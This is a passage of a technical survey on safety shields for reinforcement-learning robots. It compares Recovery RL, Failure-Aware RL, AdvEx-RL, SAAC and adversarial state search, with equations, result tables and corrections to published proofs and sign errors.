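$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H}\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right]$$

Here $\hat s$ is a predicted state and $H$ is the planning horizon, which was between 5 and 15 steps. For tasks without images, the software draws 400 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 40, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot executes only the first action, then plans again from the resulting state. For tasks with camera images, a network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the planner predicts how those numbers will change.

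Both versions did well in the navigation tasks, but the model-based version did much better in the block-pulling tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. This could happen because a plan adds up scores from many predicted states, so a single wrong score affects it less than it affects a policy that looks at one action.

### Training on the proposed action

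The task policy's records pair the action it proposed with the result of a different action, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call relabelling. To see why this helps, suppose the task policy proposes driving forward past the corner of a table, but the shield brakes instead, so the robot stays where it is and earns nothing. If braking is recorded as the action, the task policy learns only that braking is unrewarding. Its estimated reward for driving forward still includes reaching the door, so it proposes driving forward again, and the shield brakes again. If driving forward is recorded instead, that estimate drops and a route around the table starts to look better.

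Relabelling is consistent with a particular view of the problem. From the task policy's side, the robot and its patch together behave like an environment with altered rules:

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ P(s'\mid s,a_{\text{safe}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under these rules, choosing "drive forward" near a table makes the agent brake. The relabelled records describe this environment accurately, and the task policy can learn in it with a standard algorithm. The standard theory strictly applies only if the critic and the safety policy stay fixed after the first stage, because otherwise the rules change during training.

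When Thananjeyan and colleagues turned relabelling off in the block-pulling task, the agent rarely succeeded. But Shithil and Liu's agents learned their tasks without relabelling, using records of the actions the robot executed, although early in training they sometimes switched back and forth between the two policies. Their task policy trained on successful demonstrations throughout, which may have shown it a route that the shield would allow. The agent in Recovery RL's block-pulling task used demonstrations only at the start.

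Relabelling can create a security risk, because the altered environment does not penalize the task policy for proposing a dangerous action if the safety policy handles it well. A task policy trained there could learn to rely on its patch, for instance by driving at a wall because the patch always stops it in a convenient place. If an attacker disabled the patch, such an agent might be more dangerous than an ordinary one. Attaching the patch to a finished agent avoids this problem, because the task policy no longer learns and needs no relabelled records.

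Which action to record also depends on the training algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assume that the policy being trained chose every action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) accepts relabelling for Recovery RL's own algorithm but argues that it biases PPO. That claim seems too strong for a basic policy gradient. In the paper's experiments, the safety policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a designer-defined safe region, which grows on a set schedule during training, whatever the task policy proposes. The rejected proposal has no effect on what happens next, so it adds noise to the update but does not bias it in any direction on average.

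Bias arises if the software records the safety policy's action as though the task policy had chosen it. When Daneshmand and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with this kind of update, the robots fell 3 to 11 times as often during training as robots trained with the team's full method. The full method differed in other ways too, so bias may explain only part of the gap.

### How well Recovery RL worked

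Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated environments, with 10 runs each. Three were navigation tasks in which the agent knew its position, and a fourth was a maze that it saw only as images. The other two were the block-pulling task and a harder version in which a second arm moved in and out of the workspace. They also tested it on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which used an overhead camera and had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They ran each algorithm three times on the robot.

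In simulation they compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy on reward and safety together:

- **Lagrangian relaxation** adds the critic's score to the training objective and raises its weight while the risk is above the tolerance.
- **SQRL** does the same and also rejects actions with high scores.
- **Risk-sensitive policy optimisation** starts with a heavy weight on risk and reduces it to zero.
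- **Reward penalty** subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.
- **Reward constrained policy optimisation** subtracts the critic's score from the reward.

All the methods except the reward penalty used the same kind of critic, trained on the same recordings. They therefore largely share any advantage of having recorded failures, and the comparison is mostly between ways of using a critic.

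The measure was the ratio of successes to violations over all of training, with 1 added to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the surgical robot it was 3 times that of the next best method, but the only other methods tested there were Lagrangian relaxation and an agent with no safety method. The methods ranked similarly on a second robot task, which replaced the physical obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone.

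The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. An agent with 200 successes and no violations scores 201, and a single violation cuts that to 100.5. The separate counts of successes and violations still favour Recovery RL, but less dramatically. It was generally among the safest methods, and any method that had fewer violations in an environment also completed the task less often there. Another method completed the task clearly more often only in the environment with the second arm.

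Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of the method in the block-pulling task. Performance was much worse without training on recorded failures beforehand. Freezing the critic and the safety policy during practice did far less harm, which suggests that a patch could be trained once and attached to a finished agent. Recovery RL also worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and got much worse only below that. The full set contained 363 steps with violations, so a 1,000-step set with the same proportions would contain about 18. So few may have been enough because the scripted failures were very similar.

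### Violations that happened anyway

For the tasks with more than a few violations, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the safety policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

| Task | Recorded steps (with violations) | Safety policy in control: model-free | Safety policy in control: model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | 72% | 58% |
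| Block pulling | 20,000 (363) | 95% | 98% |
| Block pulling, moving arm | 20,000 (896) | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 (649) | 0% | Not run |

For violations in most of the simulated tasks, the critic had detected the danger but the safety policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues see this as encouraging, since the same critic could trigger a request for human help. On the surgical robot, however, the safety policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

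The critic probably caused some of the failures in simulation too, because a switch that comes too late counts against the safety policy. The chosen settings left the safety policy little time to act. On the surgical robot, the discount was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in n steps scores 0.55ⁿ, which is above 0.05 only if n is 5 or less. The same calculation for the other tasks gives between two and eight steps. With these settings, even a perfect critic would not trigger a switch for a certain collision nine steps ahead, and a heavy or fast machine may need longer than that to stop.

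A poor safety policy can do more harm than good, even with enough warning. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO and replaced its critic with the same growing safe region, so that differences in the critic would not affect the results. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the safety policy returned the robot to the safe region in only 70% to 91% of attempts. Ant fell about 52,000 times during training with the adapted Recovery RL, compared with 37,600 times with plain PPO, which had no safety policy. On two other robots, where the safety policy succeeded at least 97% of the time, it reduced falls from 3,900 to 1,300 and from 17,500 to 1,750.

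A weak safety policy can still be useful. SafeExplorer used the same one on Ant and fell 866 times. Besides changing the update, it trained the task policy to imitate the safety policy's actions from successful rescues only, and the task policy gradually learned to keep its balance alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a safety policy succeeds before using it in training, which is sensible for any patch.

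### Failure-Aware RL

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, apply the same design to a robot arm that has learned a task from demonstrations and then improves through practice. They want to avoid failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. They collect demonstrations of the task, of failures and of recoveries from near-failures. Recovery RL's scripts supplied no recordings of such recoveries. On the real robot, a person spent 10 to 20 minutes per task recording each kind of demonstration by remote control.

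The risk check uses a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. It compresses the current state into a list of numbers z, predicts the next z after the task policy's action, and repeats this for H steps. At each step it also predicts whether there will be a failure, ĉ. The score is the discounted sum:

$$C_H=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\;\hat c(z_i,a_i)\right]$$

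If the score is above the threshold, the safety policy acts. The check covers only failures within H steps and assumes that the task policy stays in control throughout. The safety policy first imitates the recovery demonstrations, then improves on them using recorded data. Li and colleagues train only the task policy during practice because they have little failure data, and they found that keeping the safety policy fixed made practice safer.

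The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with a million steps of practice on each. On average, it had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same training method without a patch. Other tests replaced the world model with Recovery RL's critic, or the safety policy with a planner that used the world model. The table gives the average number of episodes with failures.

| Simulated task | Failure-Aware RL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner |
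|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full method had the lowest average in every row, although its results in the last row varied by about 700 between runs, more than the differences in the table. Planning did worse than the trained safety policy here but better in Recovery RL's block-pulling tasks. A likely reason is that the safety policy here could copy successful escapes from the recovery demonstrations, while Recovery RL's model-free policy had to use the critic's scores to work out how to escape.

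Li and colleagues ran three tasks on a real Franka robot arm, with 50 practice episodes per task. The robot pushed a fragile object around a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower around in its path, and kicked a ball over uneven artificial turf. Failures fell by 73.1% on average compared with unpatched training.

Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3%, which matches the patched robot's average gain over its own scores before practice. The unpatched robot gained 15% by the same calculation, but it started from lower scores. After practice, the patched robot scored 25% higher than the unpatched one in the task with the flower, 4% higher with the ball and slightly lower with the wall. The patch clearly prevented failures, but the evidence that it helps the robot learn is weaker.

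Li and colleagues argue theoretically that training with the shield should help. When the shield replaces a risky action with a safe one, the task policy trains on the safe one. Their bound on the benefit grows with the share of proposed actions that are risky and with the reliability of the safety policy. The argument assumes that safe actions are also better for the task, which is plausible when a failure ends the episode but less so when the quickest route passes close to the table. Their method also records the safety policy's actions for PPO as if the task policy had chosen them, which causes bias.

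### What the recordings leave out

None of these experiments included an attacker. The nearest equivalents were the second arm in Recovery RL, which moved back and forth on a regular cycle, and the person with the flower, who moved it at random. Neither movement was designed to cause a failure. These results show that recorded failures can protect an agent from its own mistakes, but an attacker may cause quite different failures.

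The way researchers collect the recordings widens this gap. For their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues added noise to the trained task policy and kept the runs that failed, so that the recordings would resemble the failures likely to occur in practice. This is the right choice for preventing accidents, but an attacker who controls the proposed actions can choose ones that the task policy would almost never produce, even with noise. Recovery RL's navigation scripts cover more situations because they start in many places, but they always head for the nearest obstacle. A script like this for the furniture example would record many slow, direct collisions and perhaps no case of a robot swerving into a table at full speed. Recordings made on a dry floor also capture only dry-floor braking distances, so a safety policy trained on them will brake too late on a wet floor.

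A learned model can make such gaps harder to notice. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two forbidden areas. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of these areas, and the world model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A shield that relied on this prediction would let the car proceed. The planner in Recovery RL or the risk check in Failure-Aware RL could fail in the same way, since both depend on predicted states.

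Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations themselves as failures. They train several networks to predict the next state and count a step as unsafe when the predictions disagree by more than a set limit. They choose the limit using held-out recordings, so that most familiar steps fall below it. SEVI also switches to its safety policy when its critic is uncertain, but Shithil and Liu train that policy on predicted risk alone. Seo and colleagues' safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states, including harmless ones, but it has no experience of getting out of one if an attacker forces the robot into it.

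## Learning the safety policy from a trained adversary

Scripts, people and noisy policies produce only some of the failures that an attacker could cause. In AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues look for other failures by training an adversary to cause safety violations. A safety policy then learns to act as differently from the adversary as possible, and to move towards places where the adversary would need longer to do damage. In the furniture example, the adversary would practise driving into tables from all over the room and might discover the full-speed swerve that was missing from the scripted recordings.

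### Training the adversary

Rahman and colleagues train the adversary with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and use the safety cost in place of the reward. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a policy and a critic together and gives the policy a bonus for varied behaviour. At each step the adversary earns

$$c(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_{\text{adv}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

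Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, an adversary that had found one reliable way to hit a table would have little incentive to find another.

The adversary's critic learns the discounted sum of future costs and bonuses:

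$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_t)=c(s_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right],\qquad V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}}\left[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\right]$$

The last term is the entropy bonus, since entropy is the average of −log π. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) also gives this standard form. Rahman and colleagues print it without the γ and the α.

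The temperature α has to be chosen carefully because a violation ends the episode, and with it the bonus. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, γ is 0.9, and the adversary has three actions. With α at 0.1, picking actions at random earns a bonus of 0.11 per step, or a discounted total of about 1.1 if the episode never ends. This is slightly more than the adversary would gain from a crash, so it has no reason to cause one. A smaller α or a larger cost removes the problem.

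The adversary crashes constantly while it learns, so in practice it must train in a simulator. It can explore far more kinds of failure than Recovery RL's scripts do, but only those the simulator reproduces.

### Training the safety policy

The safety policy has two goals. One is to diverge from the adversary, and Rahman and colleagues measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{safe}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{safe}}}\left[\log\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\right]$$

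The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the safety policy favours actions that the adversary rarely takes. If the safety policy always takes the same action, the divergence in nats is minus the natural logarithm of the adversary's probability of taking that action. This is 0.69 nats if the adversary takes it half the time and 4.61 nats if the adversary takes it once in a hundred times. Over a whole run, the divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, because the environment's randomness affects both policies equally and cancels out.

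The other goal is to reach states that the adversary's critic rates as low in cost. For this, Rahman and colleagues train another critic, $Q_{\text{est}}$, towards the target

$$c(s_t)+\gamma\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\text{safe}}$$

This score describes what would happen if the safety policy chose the current action and the next one, and the adversary then took over. Later crashes add less to the score because of the discount, so the safety policy learns to head for open floor, where the adversary needs longer to force a crash.

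A safety policy that practised only on its own runs would soon stay in the middle of the room and learn little about escaping from danger. Rahman and colleagues therefore begin with a demonstration run, which they generate with the adversary, the task policy or random actions. From each state in that run, the safety policy takes over and produces a new run of its own, and it trains on these new runs. The adversary's demonstrations supply states just before a crash, and the task policy's supply states in which the finished agent will really find itself. In outline, the whole method is:

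```
Stage 1: train the adversary
  repeat
    let the adversary act; store state, action, cost, next state
    train Q_adv on the stored steps
    update the adversary to raise Q_adv plus the entropy bonus

Stage 2: train the safety policy
  repeat
    make a demonstration run (adversary, task policy or random)
    for each state in the run
      let the safety policy act from there; store the steps
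    train Q_est on the stored steps
    update the safety policy to lower Q_est
      and increase its divergence from the adversary

Stage 3: run the patched agent
  apply the usual switching rule, with Q_adv as the risk critic
```

The adversary finishes learning before the safety policy starts, so it never searches for weaknesses in the safety policy. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) avoids this by training both together, as a later section describes.

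If the adversary never discovers a particular way of crashing, neither the safety policy nor the shield learns to recognise it. Shefin and colleagues combine AdvEx-RL's safety policy with their own task-policy critic, so the two parts of their patch learn from different behaviour and are less likely to miss the same danger.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Rahman and colleagues support the method with a theorem, which states that increasing the KL divergence between a policy and the adversary can reduce the probability of a safety violation. At the end of the proof they make the stronger claim that maximising the divergence guarantees a reduction. They make three assumptions:

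1. In a safe state next to an unsafe one, an available action has some chance of causing a violation.
2. The adversary has explored enough to be optimal, so its critic can give the expected cost of any run.
3. Every state has at least one action with some chance of leading to a safe state.

The first is harmless, but the second is demanding because nobody can confirm that a neural network trained by trial and error is optimal. Even if the adversary is optimal, its critic predicts the cost of runs in which the adversary takes over, not the cost of runs in general.

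The third assumption fails for anything with momentum. If the braking robot from the first section waits too long, it reaches a state where it has not yet hit the table but every action leads to a collision. Even where the assumption holds, it guarantees little, since an action that leads to safety once in a thousand attempts would satisfy it.

The proof contains two arguments, and neither establishes the result. The first borrows a formula from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Here the expert is the adversary. Let ρ(s,a) be how often a policy visits a state and takes a given action there. For any policy π′, Rahman and colleagues equate the expected safety cost with

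$$\sum_{s,a}\rho'\cdot\frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho'}\log\frac{\rho'}{\rho_{\text{adv}}}=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\text{adv}}\log\frac{\rho'}{\rho_{\text{adv}}}=-D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,\rho')$$

They write the result with the two policies swapped, as $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})$, which is a different quantity because KL divergence is not symmetric. A bigger problem is the starting point, because the formula measures how closely a policy resembles the adversary, and a policy can crash in ways that look nothing like the adversary's.

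The second argument uses an inequality from probabilistic inference. In rearranged form, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le K+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})$$

where K does not depend on π′. Rahman and colleagues conclude from it that the expected cost falls as the divergence grows. But the inequality only sets a ceiling on the expected cost, and a larger divergence raises that ceiling.

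### A counterexample with three actions

Suppose that in some state the robot has three actions. Two are fatal, such as swerving into the table on the left or the one on the right, and the third is safe. A violation has a cost of 1. Both fatal actions score the same for an adversary trained only to cause a crash, so it may settle on the left one arbitrarily. Suppose it swerves left, swerves right and acts safely with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 respectively. The table below compares this adversary with one trained with an entropy bonus.

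| Action the safety policy always takes | Habitual adversary: probability | Divergence (nats) | Entropy-regularised adversary: probability | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left table (fatal) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.468 | 0.76 |
| Right table (fatal) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.468 | 0.76 |
| Safe action | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.063 | 2.76 |

With the habitual adversary, the right table and the safe action are equally divergent, so training a safety policy on divergence alone doesn't favor the safe action over the right table, which is fatal. More divergence can also mean more violations. A policy that picks the left table half the time and the safe action half the time has a divergence of 1.62 nats and crashes half the time. Always picking the right table raises the divergence to 4.61 nats and the chance of a crash to 100%.

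The habitual adversary is not quite optimal, because it takes the safe action 1% of the time. An adversary that always chose the left table would be optimal, but the divergence would then be infinite for both of the other actions and still would not distinguish them.

The entropy bonus fixes this particular failure. An optimal adversary with the bonus chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value:

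$$\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α at 0.5, each fatal action has weight e², or 7.39, and the safe one has weight 1, which gives the probabilities in the table. The safe action now stands out clearly. Substituting the formula into the divergence shows why:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}})=\log Z(s)-\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\right]$$

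Among policies with the same entropy, those with higher divergence have a lower expected score from the adversary's critic, which is close to the theorem's guarantee. The policy with the highest divergence always takes the action with the lowest critic score.

Even with this adversary, the theorem does not hold as Rahman and colleagues state it, because policies can differ in entropy. A policy that copies the entropy-regularised adversary exactly has zero divergence and crashes 93.7% of the time, while one that always chooses the left table has a divergence of 0.76 nats and always crashes.

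### Large divergence and similar behaviour

A misquoted inequality makes divergence look more informative than it is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions, and it lies between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the KL divergence:

$$\text{TV}(\pi,\pi')\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')}$$

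Rahman and colleagues state the reverse, that the square root of the total variation distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The divergence could then never exceed 1, yet it reaches 4.61 in the example above. Nothing later in their derivation relies on this bound. However, a policy can have a large divergence from the adversary and still behave like it most of the time, an awkward possibility that the bound would have ruled out. Suppose the adversary nearly always takes one action, and a safety policy takes the same action 90% of the time and otherwise takes an action to which the adversary gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The divergence is about 4.3 nats, but the total variation distance is only 0.1.

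### What the critic term adds

The critic term distinguishes between the two actions that divergence alone cannot separate. In the example with the habitual adversary, $Q_{\text{est}}$ is 1 for the right table and 0 for the safe action, so a safety policy that also minimises $Q_{\text{est}}$ will choose the safe action. The term matters when the adversary's policy poorly reflects its critic's scores. It would add little if the adversary followed the exponential formula exactly, because the policy would already reflect those scores.

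That is likely with continuous actions such as steering. Soft actor-critic usually represents its policy as a bell curve over actions, which has only one peak, but a robot driving between two tables can crash into either one. Suppose the adversary's bell curve centres on steering 20 degrees to the left, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Driving straight is two standard deviations from the peak, and steering 20 degrees to the right, into the other table, is four. A safety policy that drives straight gains 2 nats of divergence over one that copies the adversary, while one that steers right gains 8, so divergence would favour the crash.

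The right-hand table leads by 6 nats, so the critic term can outweigh this lead only if the table's critic score exceeds that of driving straight by more than 6. That is impossible with a cost of 1 per violation. The objective printed in Rahman and colleagues' paper has no coefficient to balance the two terms, so the size of the cost determines which one dominates.

One of AdvEx-RL's own designers makes the same basic point about divergence. Liu (2023), in *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms*, adapts the method to teams of agents, so that each can guard against a teammate that an attacker has taken over. He writes that maximising the distance from the adversary yields an action as different as possible from the unsafe one, but that "such action is not proven to be safe". He therefore adds a second objective, to minimise the adversary's advantage:

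$$A_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)-V_{\text{adv}}(s)$$

The advantage is how much better an action is for the adversary than its average action in that state. For the habitual adversary, ignoring any bonus, the average is 0.99, so the right table has an advantage of 0.01 and the safe action −0.99. Within a single state, minimising the advantage is the same as minimising $Q_{\text{adv}}$, so Liu's addition has much the same effect as AdvEx-RL's critic term. He presents it as a theoretical framework.

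### The signs in the printed objective

AdvEx-RL's final objective combines the two goals, but its printed signs do not match its purpose. Rahman and colleagues ask for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)-\big(Q_{\text{est}}(s,a)-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Expanding the inner bracket turns the last term into $+\log\pi_{\text{adv}}$, which is highest for the actions the adversary is most likely to take. The same term has a minus sign in the formula for the divergence, printed just before. The table gives the objective's value in the example with the habitual adversary, first as printed and then with the sign of the adversary term reversed.

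| Action the safety policy always takes | As printed | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Left table (fatal) | −1.02 | −0.98 |
| Right table (fatal) | −5.61 | 3.61 |
| Safe action | −4.61 | 4.61 |

Maximising the printed version sends the robot into the left table, just as the adversary would. With the sign reversed, the safe action wins.

Elsewhere, Rahman and colleagues describe the training as gradient descent on this objective, which would minimise it. Minimising corrects the adversary term but makes the critic term wrong, because the safety policy would then favour high-cost actions. The policy that minimises the printed objective chooses the right table 73% of the time and the safe action 27% of the time.

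A sign error could explain all of this. Soft actor-critic normally updates its policy by minimising $\log\pi-Q$, where a high Q is good. The printed objective has this form, with $Q_{\text{est}}-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}$ in place of Q. If $Q_{\text{est}}$ counted cost as negative, gradient descent would push the policy away from both the adversary and danger, as intended. The printed definition counts cost as positive, so it is unclear from the equations alone which signs the experiments used. AdvEx-RL did well under attack, as the next section reports, which would be surprising if the program had followed the printed signs.

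Even the repaired version needs a suitable scale for the cost, because minimising $\log\pi$ also favours varied actions. The best policy in the example would still choose the right-hand table 27% of the time with a cost of 1 per violation, but less than 1% of the time with a cost of 5.

### Searching for one agent's weak points

AdvEx-RL's adversary learns how to crash the robot in general, while an earlier design starts from the mistakes of one particular agent. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020) take a run in which a trained agent stayed safe and look for small changes to its state that would have made it fail, such as a slight shift in a robot's position that a bump in the floor might cause. The attack changes the true state once, and the agent then continues with accurate sensors and its usual policy.

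Xiong and colleagues score each run by its smallest safety margin to guide the search. For a walking robot, the margin could be the height of its body above a set minimum, so a negative score means a fall. The search method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next state to try. It tries 40 altered versions of each state, so attacking a run of 1,000 steps takes 40,000 simulated runs. A simulated humanoid's state has dozens of dimensions, so they altered only the nine measurements that best predicted failure.

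A detector learns from the search results to classify states as safe or unsafe. All states count as safe if the run stayed safe, but if it failed, every state after the alteration counts as unsafe, including those well before the fall. The detector can therefore warn of a failure early, which a classifier trained only on the moment of failure could not do.

The safety policy, which Xiong and colleagues call the auxiliary policy, is then trained in the same simulator. Its reward is the safety margin plus a detector reward, which is 1 for each state that the detector classifies as safe and 0 for any other. The detector reward trains the policy to return to states that the original agent can handle. The margin partly protects against the detector's errors, since a policy trained on the detector reward alone might learn to enter states that the detector wrongly classifies as safe.

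Their shield checks only the current state, not the proposed action, which limits the attacks it can counter. If malware replaced a sensible command with full speed ahead while the robot was in a safe state, the shield would let the command through and could respond only at the next step. AdvEx-RL's shield scores the command itself, so the shield has a chance to block it.

Xiong and colleagues tested the design on 20 trained agents. They first took the attacks that had worked on the original agent and measured how many the patched agent survived. They then ran a new search against the patched agent and measured how much the number of unsafe states had fallen. The table shows six of the agents, with the training algorithm in brackets.

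| Agent | Failures, random changes | Failures, search | Attacks survived with patch | Fewer unsafe states in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (PPO) | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| One-legged hopper (PPO) | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Two-legged HalfCheetah (soft actor-critic) | 4.40% | 5.88% | 97.9% | 62.1% |
| Four-legged Ant (DDPG) | 0.42% | 4.43% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 aircraft (PPO) | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
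| Pendulum (DDPG) | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ sharply for the humanoid and the hopper. Their patches stopped more than 90% of the attacks on the original agent, but a new search found only about a quarter fewer unsafe states than before. A defender who tested only the old attacks would have greatly overestimated the protection. The patches for the simpler systems, the Ant, and the F-16 worked well against both the old attacks and the new search.

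Xiong and colleagues claim no guarantee, because some of the altered states may be beyond rescue, such as one in which a robot's momentum will make it fall whatever it does. The detector and the safety policy may also be unreliable outside the states that earlier searches found, since they trained only on those. AdvEx-RL's adversary can cover more of the environment because it acts at every step and goes wherever it can cause a crash. However, its training doesn't target the weaknesses of the agent being patched, except through any demonstration runs that come from the task policy. Xiong and colleagues' search concentrates on those weaknesses, so a designer with enough computing time could use the altered states it finds as further starting points for training AdvEx-RL's safety policy.

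### Pushing a single policy away from an adversary

An adversary can also shape an agent that has no separate safety policy. Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022), in *SAAC*, train one policy to earn reward and keep its distance from an adversary at the same time. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\pi-Q_{\text{task}}-\beta\left(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{adv}}\right)\right]$$

The first two terms are the usual soft actor-critic loss. The last term subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and the adversary, so minimising the whole expression encourages the policy to differ from the adversary. The software adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

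The derivation starts from a more direct objective, the agent's expected reward minus the adversary's critic score. Flet-Berliac and Basu then use the exponential formula for an optimal adversary to replace the critic score with the divergence. This step is valid if the adversary is optimal and has an entropy bonus, as in the right half of the counterexample's table. They also claim that with an imperfect adversary, the replacement still gives a lower bound on the original objective. The habitual adversary contradicts this claim, because the right table gets 4.61 nats of separation with it and only 0.76 with the optimal adversary. The replacement can therefore make a fatal action look better than it is, and SAAC's policy loss has no separate critic term to correct the error.

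SAAC's adversary also never controls the robot. It learns from the steps the agent takes, so it doesn't need the thousands of deliberate crashes that AdvEx-RL's adversary does. But it therefore learns little about parts of the environment that the agent avoids, and an attacker might push the agent there.

Flet-Berliac and Basu tested three versions of their method on a simulated two-legged walker that had to keep its joint angles and speeds within limits. They ran each version nine times, for a million steps per run, and counted failures during training. Plain soft actor-critic averaged 65.9 failures. The version whose adversary was rewarded for breaking the limits averaged 48.7, and the version whose adversary sought the worst quarter of outcomes averaged 54.4. The third version, SAAC-MSD, used the mean and standard deviation of the expected reward and averaged 19.3.

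That last result is hard to attribute to an adversary. As printed, SAAC-MSD's adversary maximises the agent's own expected reward minus its standard deviation, which describes a cautious, competent policy rather than one meant to harm the agent. The software also estimates the standard deviation once per batch of data, so it is the same for every action and cannot affect the adversary's choice of action. Pushing the agent away from such a policy might help by making it explore more, but that has little to do with avoiding violations.

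Flet-Berliac and Basu used only SAAC-MSD in their larger tests on a four-legged robot. Compared with plain soft actor-critic, it reduced failures from about 8,400 to 4,600 when the robot had to keep its body upright, and from about 12,600 to 8,100 when it had to respect joint limits. The only direct evidence for repulsion from a violation-seeking adversary is therefore the walker's drop from 65.9 to 48.7, and the standard deviation between runs was about 16 for both methods.

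## Tests of patched agents under attack

Training a patch against an adversary should at least prepare it for an attacker who tampers with the agent's actions. Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL against such attacks in 2023. Shefin and colleagues later used the same kind of attack in xSRL to find an agent's weak points and to check whether a patch had fixed them.

### Replacing the agent's actions

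In the simpler of AdvEx-RL's two tests, the attacker replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, introduced the other, known as the alternative adversarial action attack. At each step an adversary takes control with probability α, and otherwise the agent acts as usual. If π is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's, the attacked robot follows the mixture

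$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

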